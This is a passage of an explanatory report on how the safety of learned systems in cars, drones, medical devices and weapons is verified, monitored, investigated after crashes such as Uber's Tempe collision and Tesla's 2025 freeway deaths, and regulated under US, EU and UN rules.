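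Simulating 1.5 million encounters could not rule out a fault in an encounter that was not simulated. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore checked ten properties with a new verifier. Earlier tools could handle only 10 or 20 units in a single layer. They proved that the advice from 42 networks is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Another property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier proved this for 41 networks, after about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

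In one failed check, a counterexample showed an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining. In another, 35 networks violated the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice for a distant, slow aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Experts had therefore written a requirement they did not really need, even though the networks have only five inputs and each has a physical meaning.

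The proofs are about advice, and nobody had yet proved that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision. The proofs also assume the five numbers are correct, so a faulty sensor could lead to the wrong advice without violating any of the properties. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier rounded numbers as it calculated. They corrected for the errors that built up, but could not guarantee that rounding never affected a result.

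### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), published in November, covers 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of about two minutes each, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered many in about two seconds. Its results on other networks varied widely.

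| Network | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (45 networks) | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | about 70,000 each | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million weights, but left more than a third of the questions open for transformers with about 70,000. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain more complicated functions than max(0, *z*). The competition's object detector, a much smaller version of the kind a car or drone might use, accepts images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The winner proved 66 of the detector's 72 properties.

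For the traffic signs, the tools tested whether small changes to the pixels could alter a network's answer. No tool proved in any case that the answer would stay the same, although the best of these networks had recognised 96% of German signs in ordinary tests.

Methods that need less computation are starting to handle larger networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports bounds for a network of 13.6 million units, but a bound may be too loose to prove anything useful, as the bound of 2 was in the small example. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes before verification begins. Driving models built on language models have billions of weights.

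Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to make more mistakes. One network in the competition sorts small photographs into ten categories, a task on which ordinary networks score well above 90%. Its developer trained it to withstand changes of up to 2 steps in each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 255. It classified 84% of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66% would stay correct under such changes. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

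Verifiers are also software, and they have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect, and one from the winner. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any other, but the scoring catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT had 10 incorrect answers on other questions. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require a written proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody would have to trust the verifier.

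### No formula for a pedestrian

The main limit on verifying a car's perception is the difficulty of stating mathematically what to verify. "The other aircraft is directly ahead and closer than a certain distance" can be written as a range of numbers, but "the image shows a pedestrian" cannot, because no set of lower and upper limits on pixel values contains all images of pedestrians and nothing else.

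*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that engineers usually verify a network on small regions around its training images because realistic images have no precise mathematical definition. A verifier might prove that the network still reports a pedestrian if every pixel in one photograph changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. Such a proof rules out some failures caused by camera noise or slight tampering. But if a person in a dark coat moves sideways by one pixel in front of a pale wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat may change by 150 steps. The proof does not cover that image or one of a different person.

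Another approach is to generate the images inside the proof. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a generative model in place of the camera. The model turns a few numbers, such as the vehicle's position, into an image, and the verifier treats the model and the controller as one large network. The range then applies to quantities that people understand. The 2026 competition included networks of this kind that draw a vehicle at a given distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. They have five inputs, one for the distance and four for variations in the surroundings. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 questions, proving 8 properties and finding counterexamples to 12.

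These proofs hold only for images that the generative model can produce. If the model never learned to produce images of a person pushing a bicycle, the proof doesn't cover that case, even though nobody decided to exclude it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of proofs that assume a fixed limit on perception errors. Their results are valid only where that assumption is true, and real surroundings may violate it.

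Instructions in words raise a similar difficulty. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token instructions, so no verifier can try them all. A developer who wants a proof could instead restrict passengers to a menu of 20 commands and check each one.

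### Backup controllers

Even if nobody can prove anything useful about a car's learned planner, engineers can let it drive inside a safe envelope, a set of situations from which a simple, checked controller could bring the car to a safe stop. A monitor calculates many times a second whether the planner's next command would take the car out of the envelope. If it would, the simple controller takes over and brakes. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture.

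For an object standing in the lane at distance *d*, the condition might be

*d* > *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 21.75 metres. The backup must therefore brake before the object is closer than that. An engineer can check this rule by the methods of ISO 26262, and it works the same way whatever the planner's reasons were.

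The guarantee depends on the numbers in the rule. On a wet road the deceleration might be only 3 metres per second squared, and the car would need 40.5 metres to stop. A backup that did not brake until the object was 21.75 metres away would hit it at more than 10 metres per second. Engineers could always assume a wet road, but the backup would then interrupt the planner more often, and sudden braking has injured people inside robotaxis and makes collisions from behind more likely. The rule also ignores anyone who steps into the lane later. A rule that covered every person on the pavement who might step out would hardly let the car move.

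The worst failure occurs when both layers rely on the same sensors. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 difficult situations, and the backup also fails in one of every 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one of every million situations. But if a tenth of the planner's mistakes happen because the perception software has missed a pedestrian, and the backup uses the same list of objects, both fail in at least one of every 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. The backup kept Motional's test car from colliding with the cyclist because it had information that the planner lacked. When faulty lidar readings made Amazon's delivery drones register a landing in mid-air, a backup that used only those readings would have made the same mistake.

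Separate sensors reduce the risk that both layers fail together, but do not remove it. Fog can affect a camera and a lidar at once, and two networks trained on the same images may have the same blind spot. To estimate how often both layers would fail together, engineers need to know what makes each one fail, and they cannot determine this by inspecting a learned layer.

A backup controller also does not improve the component it guards. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes safety checks that approve or reject each command but provide no formal guarantee about the controller itself. If the planner is often wrong, the backup will often have to intervene, and it could fail each time.

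### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A second kind of monitor checks the model's inputs and flags those unlike the training data, so that the car can slow down or a doctor can take over before the model makes a mistake. One common method compares the embedding of the new image, the network's internal summary of it, with the embeddings of the training images. If even the closest is far away, the detector raises an alarm.

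*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a car that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, the conditions the developers designed it for. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that does appear in its training data, because of how the developers set up the training.

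A detector that looks for unfamiliar images has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one. It will probably miss the sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign is familiar. Shortcuts cause the same problem. X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training images look normal to a detector, even if the network is classifying them by their source.

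Detectors that rely on a network's embeddings can also fail for the same reason as the network, which discards information that did not help it during training. If the network gives an overturned lorry with a white roof nearly the same embedding as a bright sky, the detector finds that many ordinary skies have similar embeddings and raises no alarm.

False alarms limit the detector's practical use, as they do for CW-Net's concepts. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of familiar ones, over 99% of its alarms are false. A car that stopped at each alarm would be unusable. Developers can raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar scenes.

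### Joining the evidence in a safety case

None of these measures is enough alone, so developers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. For example, a claim might be that a car stops for pedestrians, and the evidence might include test results, proofs about the backup controller, and miles driven. Developers have to show why this evidence supports the claim, and a reviewer looks for reasons it might not.

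UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 guide developers who build such a case for learned systems. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers an entire autonomous product. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards and pitfalls for the developer to address, but it prescribes no technology and sets no pass mark. Its principal author was Koopman, who disputed Waymo's account of the school-bus incidents. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, likewise calls for an argument that the AI is safe enough, supported by evidence about its data, training and testing.

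AMLAS, guidance that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, goes into the most detail about a single learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the safety argument. Hodge and colleagues, also at York, describe a process based partly on this guidance, in which testers who did not develop the model check it on data not used to train it. If it fails, the developers return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images or change a requirement.

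Yu and colleagues show what such an argument looks like for SimLingo, the research model that accepts instructions. One branch of it runs as follows:

1. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. It applies to a stated context: the car drives in a simulator called CARLA, has a camera as its sensor, and meets vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.
2. One supporting claim is that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions. Another is that it accepts safe ones.
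3. The claim about dangerous instructions divides into situations that Yu and colleagues identified in a hazard analysis, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.
4. Evidence from the system has to support the claim for each situation. For reversing, it could be a set of simulated runs in which a passenger tells the car to back up while someone is standing behind it.

The step from the fourth point to the third depends on knowing why the model behaves that way. Suppose SimLingo refuses in all 300 runs. If passengers' instructions resembled those in the test, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1%. But the model may have refused because every test instruction contained the word "reverse", in which case it might obey "go back a bit". It may also have learned to refuse all reversing. If its camera faces forwards, it cannot see the person, so a correct refusal must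 have a cause other than seeing them.

The claim that SimLingo accepts safe instructions helps testers find out why it refuses others. If they remove the person and the car still refuses, the person was not the reason. Like removing the traffic cone, this experiment tests only the causes that somebody has thought of. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile wording, conflicting perception and explainability to future work. Their work is set in a simulator, so a claim about real streets would need further argument.

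Developers can sometimes redesign the system so that the safety argument no longer depends on why the model behaves as it does. For example, they could fit a distance sensor at the back of a car and add a written rule that stops the car if anything is within two metres while it is reversing slowly. The claim that the car does not reverse into people would then rest on the sensor, the brakes and a rule that anyone can check, and it would hold even if the model misinterpreted every instruction. This works because the rule applies to any object behind the car, so the system does not have to recognise what the object is. A rule about school buses would require the learned component to recognise a bus, so the safety argument would depend on that component again.

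A new version of the model may invalidate evidence throughout the safety case, and Lee and colleagues point out that an outside supplier sometimes controls the updates. Proofs are faster to replace than driving records. If ACAS Xu were retrained, the proofs about its old weights would not cover the new ones, but a computer could repeat the 186 checks within hours. A robotaxi fleet would need months to build up a new driving record.

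### Cars, drones and medicine

The approach suits systems with a few measurable inputs and a safe fallback action. A drone's flight controller often has both. Its inputs may be position, speed and tilt, so engineers can state a range and try to prove, for example, that the network never commands a steep dive near the ground. Many multirotor drones can hover or land if the monitor raises an alarm. A safe fallback is harder to find for a fixed-wing drone, which has to keep moving to stay in the air, or for a drone above a motorway. If a network flies directly from camera images, like the one that won the race in Abu Dhabi, engineers again face the problem of defining the inputs.

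Cars have harder inputs, but slowing down and stopping is usually a tolerable fallback. Stopping can kill people in a fast lane or on a railway crossing, though in a city street it mostly causes delay. Choosing the fallback may also require the perception that has just failed. In the Cruise accident of October 2023, the car's software did not register that the pedestrian was underneath after the collision, and the car dragged her while pulling over to make the situation safer.

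Medical systems often have no safe fallback. An insulin pump that stops when its software receives unfamiliar readings prevents an overdose, but a patient with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. A sepsis alarm that stays silent for an unfamiliar patient does not protect that patient. An eye-screening program can hand the case to a doctor, since a specialist can look at the photograph next week. This works less well at night in a crowded emergency department, where the hospital may have bought the software because it had too few doctors.

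Some medical systems are well suited to proofs and written limits. A risk score may have 20 inputs, each with a meaning and a plausible range, so a verifier could check that a higher lactate level never lowers the predicted risk of infection. An insulin pump can have a fixed maximum dose that no model can override. But a maximum protects only against too much insulin, and a minimum dose meant to prevent too little could harm a patient whose blood sugar is already low. The pump still depends on the model to choose the right dose within the maximum.

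## What do investigators and regulators get to see?

Outsiders may be unable to find out why an autonomous system caused harm, because nobody can interpret its model or because its owner keeps the records secret. Investigators overcame both obstacles well enough to explain the 2018 crash in which one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The public still does not know why the Teslas involved in two fatal freeway crashes in October 2025 were stopped in live lanes.

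### How investigators reconstructed the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber car that was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel, hit a woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

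| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
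| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman walking steadily across the road, it stopped using her earlier positions. Without them, it could not work out which way she was moving and treated her as a series of new objects. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to hold back from braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in such cases the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds.

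The log also makes it possible to estimate the effect of the lost positions. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, she was about 50 metres away. If it had predicted then that she would keep crossing, the car could probably have stopped in time.

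Volvo, which built the car, ran a similar exercise for its own emergency braking system. Uber had set that system to switch off whenever the car drove itself. In 17 of 20 simulated versions of the woman's movements, the system avoided the collision, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

Investigators could build this timeline because Uber's software was modular and stored the labels and positions that its stages passed to one another. Uber gave the NTSB data covering the whole trip and, when asked, a playback of what the sensors had registered. The investigators could check part of this data against records from Volvo's control modules, which had separately recorded the car's movements around the impact, and the two sets of data agreed.

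The log did not show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Investigators did not need that explanation because two of the worst faults were in rules that people had written. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when it is too late to avoid a collision.

Before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor, between September 2016 and March 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that investigators found Arizona's authorities had collected no information from companies testing self-driving cars to monitor their safety.

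### Would an end-to-end system leave such a trail?

An end-to-end system produces a readable record of what it detected only if its developer makes it output one, as Waymo does with its list of objects. Otherwise the log has no entry for a pedestrian or a bicycle. Even if the list included a pedestrian whom the car then hit, investigators could not tell from the log whether the network had used that entry.

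Investigators could still experiment if they had the sensor recordings and the exact version of the software. They could replay the last six seconds on a computer, with the bicycle removed or the street brightened, and check whether the car brakes. This is the traffic cone test carried out after the event, with the added problem that an edited recording may differ from the network's training data in ways that change its behaviour.

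Experiments that run the model on altered sensor data require much more from the company than a log. Investigators need the model's weights, the hardware or a good imitation of it, and a way to feed in the altered data. The company must also have kept the old version of the model, which it may have replaced within weeks. Investigators therefore depend more on the company when a model is unreadable, and secrecy hinders them more than it would with readable software.

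### Two Teslas standing in live lanes

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025. At about 9:25 pm on 6 October, a lorry hit a Tesla Model 3 that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. Just after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup truck hit another stationary Model 3 on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and that driver died too.

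The Florida police said they did not know why the car had stopped. Early news reports on the two crashes apparently did not mention driver assistance, according to Gizmodo. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, made the connection by comparing press reports with the crash reports that Tesla must file with NHTSA. In the Florida case, the road, the model and the fatal outcome matched, and the times were within minutes of each other.

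Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reproduces the contents of that report's public version. The driver-assistance system is marked "Verified Engaged", the speed is 0 mph, and Tesla holds data from the car. Tesla blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and the entry on whether the system was designed for that road. Readers cannot tell whether the car was running Autopilot, Tesla's older system, or Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more capable one. Popa writes that the Arizona report has the same gaps.

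Electrek acknowledges that it does not know whether driver assistance caused the Florida death. The car might have braked for something that was not there, as in the phantom-braking complaints, or the driver might have lost consciousness and the software may then have held the car where it was. Tesla's recordings could probably show which of these happened. But if the software did brake for a phantom obstacle, Tesla's engineers might find that out and still not know what in the camera images triggered the braking. Secrecy, the first barrier, prevents the public from knowing whether the second, the difficulty of explaining the software's decisions, also applies here.

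Tesla says the missing entries are confidential business information. When the *Washington Post* sued to obtain such entries, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to compare how well each version of its hardware and software works. A list of crashes by version would allow that comparison, which safety researchers would also want to make. The argument is weaker for the description of a single crash, because it is hard to see what a competitor could copy from a sentence stating that a car braked with nothing ahead of it.

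### What recorders store

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of measurements around a crash, such as speed, braking and whether the seat belts were fastened. Under US rules, these recorders have long had to save five seconds of speed data before the impact, and a rule that NHTSA issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds for future models. If the Tesla in Florida had been standing still for longer than the recorded period, its recorder would show a speed of zero throughout. Investigators would have to look for the reason for the stop in other data that the car stores or sends to Tesla.

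Investigators may need the manufacturer's help even to get at the data. In a presentation on an earlier collision between a Tesla and a truck, NHTSA (2018) notes that no commercially available tool could read the car's event recorder. Tesla supplied other recorded data, including the speed, the pedal positions and whether the car had detected a vehicle ahead. These data showed that Autopilot was active.

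Cars that drive themselves under UN rules carry a second device, a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records show whether the driver or the system was in control, which matters in court. In Tempe, such a device would have shown that the software was in control until the operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. It would not have shown whether the software had classified what it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object.

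Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, has proposed a recorder that would fill this gap. In *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017), he makes what he calls a radical proposition, that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He argues that accident investigators would need logs of exactly what happened before and during an accident, kept by something like an aircraft's flight data recorder, and that operating a system without such a recorder should be illegal. He and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University have named the device an "ethical black box", after the aircraft recorder.

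Winfield distinguishes five groups who need transparency: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and society as a whole. An elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot why it did something and get an answer she understands. Technical details and verified test results would not help her, but a certifier needs them. His proposal led to IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard that sets out measurable levels of transparency for different groups.

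The recorder works well for software like Uber's, because a robot that runs on written rules or separate modules can log which rule it applied or which object it detected. For an end-to-end network, a recorder can preserve every input and every number inside the model, but investigators cannot interpret the decision from that record. The record would still help them, because they could replay the scene.

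### What US companies have to report

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes of driverless cars, and of cars whose driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla filed its two reports because of this order. The agency receives the full text, but companies can ask it to withhold some entries from the public. According to Electrek, the crash description is missing from the public version of 99.9% of Tesla's 3,763 driver-assistance reports. Few other carmakers withhold their descriptions. IIHS's researchers could judge the severity of Waymo's crashes because at least part of each description was public.

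When NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD manoeuvres that break traffic laws, it listed crash reports filed under the order among its sources, along with media reports. The filings also inform the public indirectly. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* describes a Model 3 that crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, killing its driver. No police statement or news report had mentioned driver assistance, and its use became known only through Tesla's filing.

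A crash report covers one event. It does not have to explain the software's decision, and it does not include the number of miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey describes "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data collection and urges NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims that FSD is far safer than human driving.

### The sealed Dutch review

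In Europe, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a driver-assistance system, so a regulator has to judge the system before the first crash. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 after its own tests. It has not published its reasoning or its test results.

For *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) obtained emails between Tesla and the regulator RDW through a public-records request. Tesla had been pressing RDW since late 2024 to keep documents about the review confidential, and in April 2025 it asked for an assurance that they would never be released. RDW told Reuters that it withheld them on its own judgement, to protect Tesla's commercial secrets, and not because Tesla had asked. Six other European regulators, among them those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to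 release test data on Full Self-Driving, including what RDW sent them.

RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's crash statistics and tested the system on closed tracks and public roads. It has not specified how it measured safety. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," as quoted in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, told Reuters that the test procedures and the analysis should be public.

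Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the review by the Dutch regulator, RDW, less intensive and had some success in setting its methods. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation who read the emails were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine and does not compromise its independence. The emails do not show that RDW's conclusion was wrong, but nobody can confirm it without the test results.

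Tesla also sent European regulators its own research, which compared FSD cars driven by the company's professional drivers with Teslas driven by ordinary owners. The comparison covered tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, far too few to measure crash rates. By the rule of three, even 500,000 miles without a death would be compatible with a death rate hundreds of times that of human drivers. Tesla therefore counted substitutes such as hard braking, honking and use of the turn signal. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the work for Reuters found no evidence in it that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

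Other countries are relying heavily on the Dutch work, according to Claims Journal, so one sealed review may decide the matter for the whole EU. Approval across the bloc needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of its population. A vote was expected on 6 October 2026, but *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported beforehand that the agenda instead set aside 25 minutes for further discussion, and no vote took place. Germany's transport minister backed fast approval the next day, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026).

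The following meeting was due on 1 December, but The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that it has moved to 15 December. A vote is possible on that date, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels. Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in approving the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving.

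### What the law demands

A rule can require an explanation of a system's decisions, evidence that the system performs well, or only documents. Most of the main rules for cars, medical devices and weapons require evidence of performance, but they differ in who gets to see it.

| Rule | Main demand | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Documents | NHTSA, and the public in part |
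| UN rules on automated driving | Evidence of performance | The approval authority |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Evidence of performance | The government and its inspectors |
| US rules for medical devices | Evidence of performance | The FDA, with a public summary |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Documents, and output that users can interpret | The organisation using the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that people can oversee | The people who supervise the system |
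| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a decision | The person affected |
| US Directive 3000.09 on weapons | Evidence of performance | Military reviewers |

### Cars

UN Regulation 171, under which the Dutch approved Tesla's system, covers driver assistance that a person supervises. The manufacturer must document its safety analysis, the authority tests the car, and the manufacturer later reports safety-critical events. Tesla applied for an exemption under EU law for features that the existing rules do not allow. The exemption requires test results showing at least an equivalent level of safety. None of these rules requires anyone to explain why the car took a particular path or to publish the results.

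Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and requires the data storage system described above. An expert group approved the text of a broader UN regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026, but the regulation is not yet in force. It would require a safety case, tests, reports from cars in use, and an audit of the manufacturer's system for managing safety. An end-to-end car could meet these requirements if the evidence were good enough.

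Under these UN rules, a manufacturer can keep the most sensitive analysis on its own premises and let the regulator inspect it there. This lets the regulator see material that a company might refuse to share if copies could leak, but the regulator may have little in its files to publish later.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of ordinary human drivers, and harder to measure. The company behind an authorised car must share safety information with the government, and withholding it or giving false information is a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents to reduce future risk without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

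US federal law does not require cars to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the safety standards, and NHTSA can ask questions afterwards. It sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, a robotaxi. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla answered, but that the public version of its answers contains no information.

The EU's AI Act sets transparency requirements for AI systems, but little of it applies directly to cars. Cars are regulated under vehicle-approval law, and the European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Civil drones are in a similar position under aviation law, and the Act does not apply to military systems.

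### Medical devices

The AI Act applies to many medical systems, because it treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. Article 13 requires such a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The developer must supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, in which circumstances it may fail, and how to read its logs.

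The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer could argue that a black box complies if the hospital knows what a score of 0.8 means and how often such a score is wrong. On a stricter reading, clinicians cannot interpret a score unless they know what produced it. The courts have not yet had to choose between these readings.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. This assumes that a supervisor with suitable tools can recognise a bad output. The experiments with clinicians give limited support for that assumption, since explanations mostly failed to help them catch the AI's errors.

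Only Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation. Suppose an emergency department uses AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and a man it ranked low becomes seriously ill. He can ask the hospital for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This comes close to the answerability that Coeckelbergh wants. The hospital could comply by telling him that the software rated his risk as low based on his pulse and temperature and that a nurse accepted the rating, even if it did not know how the model weighed the two readings.

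The right covers a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. If software misread a woman's scan, she would usually have no claim under it.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products. Article 86 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems now apply from the later dates, so the right probably has little practical effect yet.

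In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses whether a device is safe and effective. It authorised LumineticsCore, the eye-screening program, on the basis of a trial of 900 people. The program correctly identified 87% of those who had more than mild disease and 91% of those who did not. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that developers of AI devices also describe their training data and how the devices perform in different groups of patients. A developer can get a plan for later changes approved in advance, including the tests that each new version must pass, which partly addresses the concern about retraining.

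US law does reward explanations in one place. Some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. An infection score whose reasoning doctors can follow might qualify for this exemption, and its developer could then sell it without the FDA's authorisation. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, however well its output is explained. The law therefore accepts an explanation as a partial substitute for evidence of performance, although doctors do not always notice when software is wrong, even if they can follow its reasoning.

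### Weapons

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who tries to disrupt them. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and the system's status, which they could do without knowing how the network recognises a tank.

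The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a stricter, binding rule. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, and for limits on what all other autonomous weapons can target and on how long and where they can be used.

In a related proposal, Article 36, a group that works to prevent harm from weapons, calls for a legal requirement that weapons have "explicability", meaning that people can understand the inner workings of a technology well enough to hold someone accountable for its use. It observes that civil law and policy have begun to require this of other technologies. It would be odd to require it of systems that refuse loans but not of systems that kill. The requirement would rule out some weapons. For the rest,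 it would give reviewers something to check during development and help courts judge attacks.

The group takes its name from an article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. States do not have to publish these reviews. An army may therefore approve an opaque weapon based on a file that no outsider sees, as RDW did with Tesla's software. The army can justify this secrecy on security grounds, which are harder to dispute than trade secrets.

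The United States, Russia and India reject a new treaty and have argued that the existing laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, whatever the technology. The United States adds that autonomy can make strikes more accurate and so protect civilians. On this view, a commander needs to know what a weapon will do, and thorough testing can establish that without an explanation.

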